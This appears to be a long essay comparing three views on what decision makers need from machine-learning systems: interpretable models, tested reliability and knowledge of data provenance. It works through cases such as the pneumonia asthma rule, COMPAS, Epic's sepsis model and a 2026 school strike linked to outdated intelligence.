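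In practice, they say, people fill this gap with intuition. That worked in the asthma and snow cases because anyone with some background knowledge could see the mistake. If the pneumonia model had instead linked survival to skin cancer, a doctor could not have told whether this was a flaw in the data or a discovery. Employers face the same difficulty with a finding that workers who install their own web browser stay longer in their jobs. One analyst suggested that such people make informed choices, which sounds plausible, but it is easy to invent a story like that for almost any pattern. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies had been in the snow, and they concluded that the story would have been just as convincing the other way round.

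Machine learning is useful largely because it finds patterns that people miss, so banning every rule that seems strange would lose much of its value. Selbst and Barocas would rather have developers record why they built the model as they did. They imagine a lender whose model uses social media data and rejects Black applicants more often than others. When asked in court what social media has to do with credit, the engineer can only answer that the data show a link. But the records might show that the team had tested the model with and without the social media data and found that using it reduced the racial gap, which no explanation of an individual refusal would reveal.

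The best reply comes from the legal scholar Pauline Kim, whom Selbst and Barocas quote. She argues that people must be able to interpret a model before they can even debate whether its grounds are acceptable. Selbst and Barocas accept this and call solving inscrutability a necessary step. The court, for example, could not have asked about social media without knowing that the model used it.

The benefit of being able to question an explanation depends on who can answer. A doctor who reads that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk can use medical knowledge to work out what went wrong. A recruiter who reads that an applicant's choice of browser raised their score can ask why the browser should count, but will need the people who built the model to answer.

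## The view that high-stakes decisions need interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A recruiter using an interpretable model could see in its rules why a choice of browser raised an applicant's score, and would not need a separate explanation.

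### Rudin's argument

Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong." If a simple explanation of an opaque model gave the model's output in every case, people could use the explanation instead of the model. A post hoc explanation must therefore sometimes differ from the model's output. If it agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, someone reading the explanation for a single case can't tell whether that case is among the other 10 percent.

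An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly from inputs the model doesn't use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a model that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal record are correlated with race, so race can help predict the scores of a tool that doesn't use it.

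This premise is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. A counterfactual explanation, by contrast, is one narrow claim, for example that the lender would have granted the loan on an income of £45,000, and anyone who can run the model can check it. The claim can be exactly true, but it leaves out nearly everything else about the model, which Rudin also objects to.

Rudin's second premise is that opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones on structured data, meaning tables in which each column has its own meaning, such as age or number of arrests. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that this effect makes simple, accurate models likely. When chance plays a large part in outcomes,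 complicated models do worse on new cases, so developers switch to a simpler class, in which many models perform about equally well. Simple functions can also closely approximate complicated ones, so this large set of good models probably includes one that a person can read, though this isn't guaranteed for any particular dataset.

A comparison with COMPAS shows how simple such a model can be. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the list of rules that

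minimises (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin reports that the list makes both kinds of error about as often as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake. A judge can check three rules in seconds, and can also see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women and object to it.

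Rudin concludes that anyone who uses an opaque model for a high-stakes decision should have to justify it, and had not yet found an application that needed an opaque model. The paper suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Rudin doubts that the market will produce interpretable models on its own, since companies have no obvious way to charge for a model that consists of only three rules.

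### A score that fits on a card

A scoring system is a model whose score a person can calculate by adding a few whole numbers. Rudin reproduces one that estimates the chance of an arrest within three years of release from prison. An algorithm used data to choose the items and their points. The system adds one point for two or more earlier arrests, another for a longer record, and another for any arrest under a local ordinance. It also adds a point for people aged 18 to 24 at release and subtracts one for those aged 40 or over.

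| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Someone who leaves prison at 24 with no earlier arrests has a score of 1 and an estimated risk of 50 percent. If the file has the wrong birth year and the person is really 25, the score should be 0 and the estimated risk 26.9 percent. Even if the file is right, an officer can see that turning 25 nearly halves the estimate. Nobody's actual risk changes that much overnight, so the officer has grounds to treat the risk of a person two weeks short of 25 as somewhere between the two estimates.

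The card also helps decision makers weigh facts that are not on it. The percentages follow the formula 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by e, about 2.7. So among people with the same score, a fact that is 2.7 times as common in those who avoid arrest as in those who are arrested cancels one point. With the card, the bail officer who could not find out whether the model had used a new address would only have to read the list of factors. Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and suspects that many judges do not know this.

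A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves, which avoids sudden jumps at a birthday:

g(p) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here p is the probability of the event, g converts it to the logarithm of the odds, and each f is a graph showing how much one input adds or subtracts. A person can work out a score by reading a value off each graph and adding the values. In a model of deaths from pneumonia, the value on the age graph is about −0.25 for patients under 50 and 0.35 for those 85 and over. The difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8. Some versions add a few graphs for pairs of inputs that matter together.

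### The asthma rule

That pneumonia model comes from the best-known case for readable models. In the mid-1990s a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, described in 2015 what happened. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

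Another program, less accurate but readable, produced the rule linking asthma with a lower risk of death. When the researchers asked the doctors about it, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of Caruana's account. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so their low death rate did not mean they could safely be sent home.

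The neural networks had almost certainly also learned that asthma lowers risk. The team knew ways to fix this fault, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but it rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else needed fixing. For example, the networks might also have learned that pregnant women were safe to send home, if those women had received aggressive treatment too. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had the same fault, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

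Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to 14,199 patients from the project. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. That gain of 0.014 is most of the roughly 0.02 by which the neural networks had beaten logistic regression on these patients. The asthma pattern appeared again, on its own graph, which the researchers could delete or redraw. They also found that chest pain and chronic lung disease seemed to lower the risk, and suspected the same cause as for asthma. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) added that the unrepaired model is right for health insurers. An insurer wants to know who will die under the usual care, while a hospital is deciding what care to give.

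Reading the model revealed a fault that ordinary testing would have missed, because the patients whose records were set aside for testing had received the same intensive care. But researchers and doctors found the fault at a project meeting, before any hospital had used the model, and the rule was obviously absurd. Fixing the model also took judgement, because if nearly all the patients with asthma got intensive care, the data can't show how high their risk would be without it.

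### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Older comparisons mostly support Rudin. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven additive models against seven common alternatives on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off. Since then, developers have released tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance that can make predictions from a new table without further training.

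On at least one large medical dataset, the new models did almost no better than an additive model. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, compared ten models at identifying which of 442,067 Americans had had a heart attack. The additive model reached an AUC of 0.8430 and the best foundation model 0.8440. The choice of inputs mattered far more. Earlier studies had included a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which often follow a heart attack, and removing the two lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05.

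The additive model detected 75.4 percent of past heart attacks in women and 89.0 percent in men. Bin Tareaf and colleagues cut the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 1.0 by editing the model's graphs. But setting separate thresholds for women and men, which is also possible with an opaque model, worked about as well.

Opaque models lead in broader rankings. TabArena is a benchmark of 51 datasets, chosen from 1,053 to represent real-world tables. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its top ten are all either foundation models or systems that automatically tune and combine other models. In *TabPFN-3* (2026), the strongest version of an earlier foundation model beats every model outside its family by more than 200 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about three comparisons in four. However, Elo scores depend on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model that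 is slightly better on nearly every dataset gets a large lead. The value of a lead depends on the decision, and an agency can measure it only by testing both opaque and interpretable models on its own cases.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a test of a system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. Interpretable rules settled 93.5 percent of the 21,574 test cases, and an opaque model decided the rest. The average penalty for errors was 9.1 percent higher than if the opaque model had decided every case. Most of the increase came from kidneys that only one of the interpretable models could certify. Rudin's proposed ban would not apply here because it covers only cases of equal performance, so someone would have to decide whether readable rules are worth the worse performance.

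Interpretable models also take more work to build, as Rudin acknowledges. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, they found no stable ranking of the methods, so a developer has to try several, and the ones that search for the smallest models took much longer to train.

With images and text, opaque models are much more accurate than models that a person can follow from start to finish. A single pixel means nothing alone, and chance has little effect on the correct label, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin wrote in 2025 that immensely complex networks dominate both fields. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, maintain that image models can be interpretable without losing accuracy, but they mean partly interpretable. One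 such network identifies a bird by comparing its head or throat with those of birds in the training pictures. A user can see which parts it matched, but not the full calculation behind the match.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that the company Guide Labs designed to show which human-readable concepts contributed to each output. Its average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. A caseworker could use it to see which concepts contributed to a recommendation, but nobody can follow a calculation with eight billion parameters. If a table of facts is enough for the decision, the agency can still choose a scoring system instead.

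### Do people catch more mistakes with a readable model?

Rudin's argument is about models, but an interpretable model that matches an opaque one's accuracy is of little use to decision makers who judge no better with it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people do judge better, using four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. In the first three experiments, the model used either two inputs or eight, and the researchers either showed its weights or hid them. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with rare exceptions, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

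In the first experiment, people who saw the clear two-input model were better than the other groups at guessing what it would predict (p < 0.001). But they followed its predictions no more closely than people given the hidden eight-input model followed theirs (p = 0.5). On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better by accepting the model's prediction. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not (p = 0.003).

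| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Correction of the model's large mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with visible weights |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse with visible weights |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants got a warning about odd apartments | Worse with visible weights, but only without the warning |

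Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people and distracted them from the odd apartment, and the effect of the warning is consistent with that explanation. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights made the worst predictions on ordinary apartments. This suggests that the pneumonia model, which has 56 graphs, may also overload people.

Rudin's side comes closest to an answer in a 2021 paper, where Rudin and colleagues state as a principle that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and may equally lead to distrust. On this view, the clear model did not fail just because people followed it no more than the hidden one. The bathroom result is harder to reconcile with the principle, because participants had everything they needed to distrust that price and still moved too little away from it.

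A better defence is that readable models help the people who check a model before anyone relies on it. When Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, she found that power engineers could use a readable model to spot errors in the data. The apartment experiments also support this, since the researchers designed the misleading apartments by looking at the model's weights. They had time and knew what to look for. Their participants were not property experts, and an experienced valuer might have noticed the bathrooms.

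For people who decide case by case, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest flagging unusual cases, hiding the weights until someone asks for them, and having people make their own estimate before they see the model's. Douglas County's teams already made their own estimates first.

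## The view that tested reliability is enough

Advocates of testing think a decision maker can rely on a system that has proved accurate on similar cases, even if nobody can explain how it works. They would not have asked anyone in the apartment experiments to study the model's weights.

### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, although its mechanism remains uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London argues from such treatments to medical AI, on four premises:

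1. Medicine knows too little about the causes of many diseases for a plausible explanation to be good evidence that a treatment works.
2. Careful testing can show that a treatment or a prediction works even if nobody can explain it.
3. Doctors' own judgements often rest on associations they cannot spell out, so a demand for explanations holds AI to a standard that people do not meet.
4. A less accurate system leaves more patients undiagnosed or needlessly tested, however easy it is to understand.

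London concludes that, where little is known about causes, doctors may use an opaque system for the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and that nobody should insist on explanations at the expense of accuracy.

The history of breast cancer treatment supports the first premise. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Engineers understand the forces on a bridge far better than those surgeons understood cancer, and London accepts that engineers can justify a design by explaining it.

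Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* because they doubt the explanations themselves. They think current methods are unlikely to give doctors grounds for trust or protect against bias in decisions about individual patients. They prefer thorough validation and warn against requiring explainability. Better explanation methods would weaken their argument, but London's would hold even if the model could be explained perfectly, because the explanation would still not show that the patterns in the model are causes.

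### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain when a doctor is justified in believing an opaque system's output. Their account, computational reliabilism, is based on reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In an example from *Grounds for trust* (2019), which applied the theory to computer simulations, Peter is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers is usually reliable. Similarly, a doctor is justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose is right if the software that calculated it is reliable.

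Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot provide this justification. If a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This argument works against post hoc explanations but not against the interpretable models Rudin recommends, because a judge who reads the three rules of such a model is reading the model itself.

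They name four signs of reliability:

- Developers have checked the program against known solutions and real data.
- The results do not depend on some artificial feature of the model.
- The methods have a record of success elsewhere.
- Experts have judged the system sound.

The role of transparency in Durán and Jongsma's account is unclear. They say that the account does not require transparency, but they also call it necessary, although not sufficient, for establishing reliability. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out this conflict in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*.

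People can accept a result as reliable and still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe a system that detects an increased risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups put safety first and may agree on the probability of infection, but they have different thresholds for acting.

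### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Véliz and colleagues observe that aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, but many models change as they receive new data. A model that stays the same can also go out of date. In their hypothetical example, a system correctly predicts severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, so the system now overestimates how severe local patients' cancers are, and some patients have unnecessary surgery. A patient who does well after an unnecessary operation looks like a success, so Véliz and colleagues think that only a randomised trial would reveal the harm.

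Drug trials also measure whether a drug helps patients, by comparing those who get it with those who do not. Most tests of models only compare predictions with stored records of what has already happened, so they cannot show whether doctors would have acted on the predictions or whether patients would have benefited.

London's conditions for using an opaque system include trials against standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, use only for the tasks tested, and regular checks afterwards. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail, and comparable trials would presumably stop many AI systems too. The comparison with drugs therefore supports relying on a system that has passed such trials, but gives much weaker support for relying on one that has only done well on old records.

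### What the decision maker would need to know

On this view, the decision maker needs a test record instead of an explanation. The record should give:

- how often the system misses real cases and how often it raises false alarms, at the threshold in use
- its calibration, for example whether a score of 60 means a 60 percent risk
- separate results for the groups of people it assesses
- results from places other than the one where the developers built it
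- the date of the last check, and which version the testers used
- known conditions of failure, such as a missing input

A single accuracy figure cannot replace this record. Suppose a system screens two groups of 1,000 people, each with 100 who are ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people it flags | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Healthy people it flags | 90 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
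| Chance that a flagged person is ill | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that an unflagged person is ill | 1.2% | 8.3% |

The system is right about 900 people in each group, and its alarms are equally trustworthy in both. But it misses 10 of the ill people in group A and 80 in group B. A doctor who orders more tests whenever the risk is above 5 percent should therefore test everyone in group B, including those the system has not flagged, but could not know this from the overall accuracy.

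Good results in one country may not carry over to another. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) reports that in South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' conclusions. The doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but the disagreement was a good reason to test the system locally.

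### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs, and it is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis warning model from Epic Systems, an electronic health records company. Epic built the first version with data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

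Researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model in 2021. They compared the model's scores with recorded cases of sepsis in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic's fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

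Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 percent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and about 6,100 of these were false alarms. It caught only 183 cases that doctors had not treated with antibiotics in good time. By these figures, the model was right in about 80 percent of the stays, while a model that never raised an alert would have been right in about 93 percent.

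Both sets of AUC figures may be correct. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise.

The result also depends on which scores the testers count. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score until the patient went home. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 when they also left out scores from after staff had ordered treatment or tests for it. The model used antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent performance probably came from doctors who already suspected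 sepsis, and a doctor who took its alert as a second opinion would have counted that suspicion twice.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Andrew Wong had also led the 2021 test. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. The new version is harder to interpret because it combines many decision trees, while the old one was a logistic regression. But Epic corrected other faults at the same time, and each site adjusted the model to its own patients, so the new design may not account for all of the improvement.

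In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran the second version on 198,494 patient encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing staff the scores. Together, the two studies provide most of the test record a doctor would need.

| What the doctor needs to know | Finding for the second version | Source |
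|---|---|---|
| Errors of each kind | At thresholds that catch 60% of cases, 74–87% of alarms are false | Wong and colleagues |
| Calibration | A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk | Dutta and colleagues |
| Results by group | AUC of 0.89 overall, but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department | Dutta and colleagues |
| Other sites | The score that catches 60% of cases ranges from 14 to 37 | Wong and colleagues |
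| Last check | Data collection ended between September 2024 and March 2025 | Wong and colleagues |
| Known failure | No reliable score in the first hour without a blood count | Wong and colleagues |

The difference between 0.89 and 0.75 matters to a doctor on a ward. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted. Very few of these people had sepsis, and including them raises the overall figure, but the ward doctor never sees them. The different thresholds matter too, because a score of 20 would trigger an alert at only one of the four health systems.

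The doctor also needs to know which version the hospital runs. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Even with the full record, the doctor would not know whether the alerts save lives, because Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure the effect on deaths.

### One patient and an average

An error rate describes a group, but a doctor has to decide about one patient, who belongs to many groups. Narrower groups are more relevant to that patient but contain fewer cases. The study by Dutta and colleagues included 1,397 obstetric admissions, with one case of sepsis under each of two definitions and none under a third. The AUC was 0.80 under one of the first two definitions and 0.04 under the other, so it is useless as a guide to the next obstetric patient.

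Durán and Jongsma reply in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that the list of reliability indicators is open and could include, for example, a measure of uncertainty. This would help a doctor tell doubtful outputs from firm ones. London would add that doctors already face this problem with drugs, because their patients often differ from the people in the trials.

Tested reliability is a good reason to follow a system when the doctor knows nothing unusual about the patient. It is less helpful when the doctor knows, for example, that a drug has made the patient's heart race, because the test record does not show whether the system already accounts for the drug.

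### A good prediction of the wrong thing

In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It reached an AUC of 0.954 on more than 1,850 identity photographs. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that the network had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing its outputs, because what counts as a crime depends on law and social circumstances, and the network used only facial features.

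Durán's version of computational reliabilism therefore requires a reliable system to draw on established knowledge of its subject and stand up to scrutiny from other researchers, as well as perform well technically. These requirements deal with the face classifier, but adding them means giving up the claim that good test results are enough. Somebody has to judge whether the target is the right one, and experts may disagree. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same encounters and found between 2,366 and 5,832 cases, with AUCs from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition.

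London's conditions suggest testing the decision as well as the prediction, a reply that still relies on testing alone. The pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk had correctly learned who dies under the usual care. A hospital that wanted to use the model to send low-risk patients home would have to test that use, and a trial that counted deaths could expose the mistake of sending patients with asthma home without anyone reading the model. But some of those patients would have gone home before the trial exposed the mistake, whereas reading the model exposed it beforehand.

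Durán and Jongsma also think doctors need more than test results. In their reply to critics, they write that doctors must at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality.

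## The view that the origin of the data matters most

A model learns patterns from past records and applies them to new cases, whether or not they still hold. Advocates of this view conclude that a decision maker most needs to know who made those records, about whom, when and for what purpose. They argue that someone who knows this can often predict where a model will fail, even if its logic looks sensible and its test results look good.

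Tests can miss these failures because developers usually take the test cases from the same source as the training data, so a group of people left out of the records is left out of the tests too. Reading the model may not be enough either. The asthma rule in the pneumonia model was easy to read, but only someone who knew how hospitals had treated patients with asthma could explain it.

For *"Everyone Wants to Do the Model Work, Not the Data Work"*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who built AI systems in India, parts of Africa and the United States. Ninety-two percent of them had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data caused trouble much later.

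### How the origin of data causes errors

A model can do worse on people who are scarce in its training data. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Imbalance in Medical Imaging Datasets Produces Biased Classifiers*, trained networks on chest X-rays with different proportions of men and women, and the networks did worse on whichever sex was underrepresented. Data can also include people but record little about them. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks points out that when families pay for private therapy or drug treatment, it is not recorded in the public databases behind Allegheny County's tool. The same problem could arise in wealthy Douglas County, whose model also relies heavily on benefit records. A supervisor who knows this has reason to doubt a low score for a family that has never claimed benefits.

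Records also go out of date. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alerts, as Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. Epic had built the model on patients from before the pandemic, when a fever was better evidence of bacterial sepsis. Covid patients also had fevers, so the model raised false alerts. A doctor who knew the dates of the training data could have expected this before anyone could retest the model.

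The labels in training data may record people's decisions rather than the truth. Around 1980, St George's Hospital Medical School in London began using a program that imitated its selectors' choices of whom to interview. Lowry and Macpherson report in *A Blot on the Profession* (1988) that the program agreed with the selectors in 90 to 95 percent of cases, and that it marked down women and applicants with non-European names. The program was accurate by the school's own measure, which was agreement with the selectors. Reading the program revealed the bias. It would have been harder to find in a model that never saw names but learned the same preference from schools and addresses.

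A model may learn a shortcut that works only at the sites that supplied its data. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used X-rays from Mount Sinai hospital in New York, where 34 percent showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where about 1 percent did. A network could tell almost perfectly which of the two sites an X-ray came from. Ranking patients' pneumonia risk by site alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gives an AUC of 0.86. The pneumonia network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from these two sites but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A doctor in Indiana who knew the two sites' pneumonia rates would have had good reason to discount the 0.931.

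A system's outputs can shape its future data. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police have 60 recorded offences from one and 40 from the other. A program sends ten extra patrols to the first district, and each patrol finds two offences. The district now has 80 of 120 records, or 67 percent instead of 60, so the program's forecast appears correct. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a published predictive-policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers mainly to poor, non-white areas, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city.

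Knowing about these problems gives a decision maker reason to doubt a score but doesn't show how wrong it is. The Douglas County supervisor cannot tell from the data's origin how large the error in a wealthy family's score is, or even be certain that the score is too low. Only a test on similar families could show this, though the supervisor can tell from the data's origin which test to ask for.

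### Datasheets, model cards and audits

Buyers of electronic components get a datasheet that lists operating conditions and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar document for datasets. The people who make a dataset would answer several dozen questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what they removed, what it should not be used for, and who maintains it. Some of the published facts about Douglas County's training data would belong in such a datasheet.

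| Entry on the datasheet | What a supervisor could infer |
|---|---|
| The reports date from January 2015 to September 2016 | The model reflects practice that was over two years old when teams first saw a score |
| The records combine eleven counties | Some patterns may come from counties that handle cases differently |
| The label is removal from home | Dangers that officials tended to miss may not raise the score |
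| 218 of the 460 predictors come from benefit programmes | A low score may mean less for a family that has never claimed |
| The developers took out 41 race-related variables | Other inputs may still carry information about race |

Published accounts conflict on whether the data included Douglas County itself, and a datasheet would have settled that too. But filling in the right-hand column takes some knowledge of child protection and statistics, and a supervisor with twelve minutes for a report would need someone else to fill it in beforehand.

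A model card describes the trained model instead of the data. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) suggests a page or two on the model's intended uses, its error rates for different groups, and the data used to test and train it. One example card, for a model that detects smiles, shows that it mislabels older men as smiling more often than other people. Mitchell and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to disclose their training data, so a card can report performance in full but include almost nothing about where the data came from. American health regulators went further with a list of 31 facts about predictive software for hospitals.

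Both documents depend on what the developer knows, and developers often get their data from someone else. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources. On popular hosting sites, over 70 percent of the datasets had no licence listed, and over half of the listed licences were wrong. A licence is one of the easier facts to keep with a dataset, so when people copy and repackage data, details such as who labelled it are probably lost at least as often.

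### Tracing one output to its training examples

Training data attribution identifies the records that shaped a particular output. The simplest method is to delete a record, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Suppose a hospital predicts the length of a patient's stay by averaging five past stays of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 days. The prediction is 6 days. Without the 18-day stay it would be 3, so this one record accounts for half of the prediction. A doctor who looks up the record may find that the patient was well but had nowhere to go, and can then disregard that stay.

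Nobody can retrain a large model once for every record. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining:

change in error on this case ≈ (1/n) × g(case)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(record)

Here n is the number of training records. Each g is a gradient, which measures how the error on one example changes as the model's parameters change, and H measures how sharply the average training error curves around the trained model. The estimate assumes a straight-line change from the current model, so it can be inaccurate. For the hospital's average, the method estimates that deleting the 18-day stay would shorten the prediction by 2.4 days, but the true change is 3 days.

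Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the errors can be much larger in deep networks. In large language models, there may also be no single record to find. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that influence was typically spread over many training passages.

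Biased data can also be hard to find with influence scores. If a thousand records share the same fault, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a low score. The method is better at finding an odd record than a fault that runs through the whole dataset, and advocates of provenance mostly worry about the second kind.

### Where the facts of the case came from

The data about the case at hand has a different origin from the training data. A model trained on excellent data can read an old photograph correctly and still be wrong about what is there today. The child-welfare call workers who noticed miscalculated histories were checking the provenance of the case data.

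On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, while *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports 123 children killed. The school was among hundreds of sites hit in an opening bombardment that relied on the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled intelligence and command platform running on Palantir's software.

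Press reports citing US officials confirm American involvement in the missile strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India also lists stale satellite imagery as a cause and attributes these conclusions to Pentagon investigators. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that President Trump told reporters in June, "I don't think it was us," and that he had not read the Pentagon's report.

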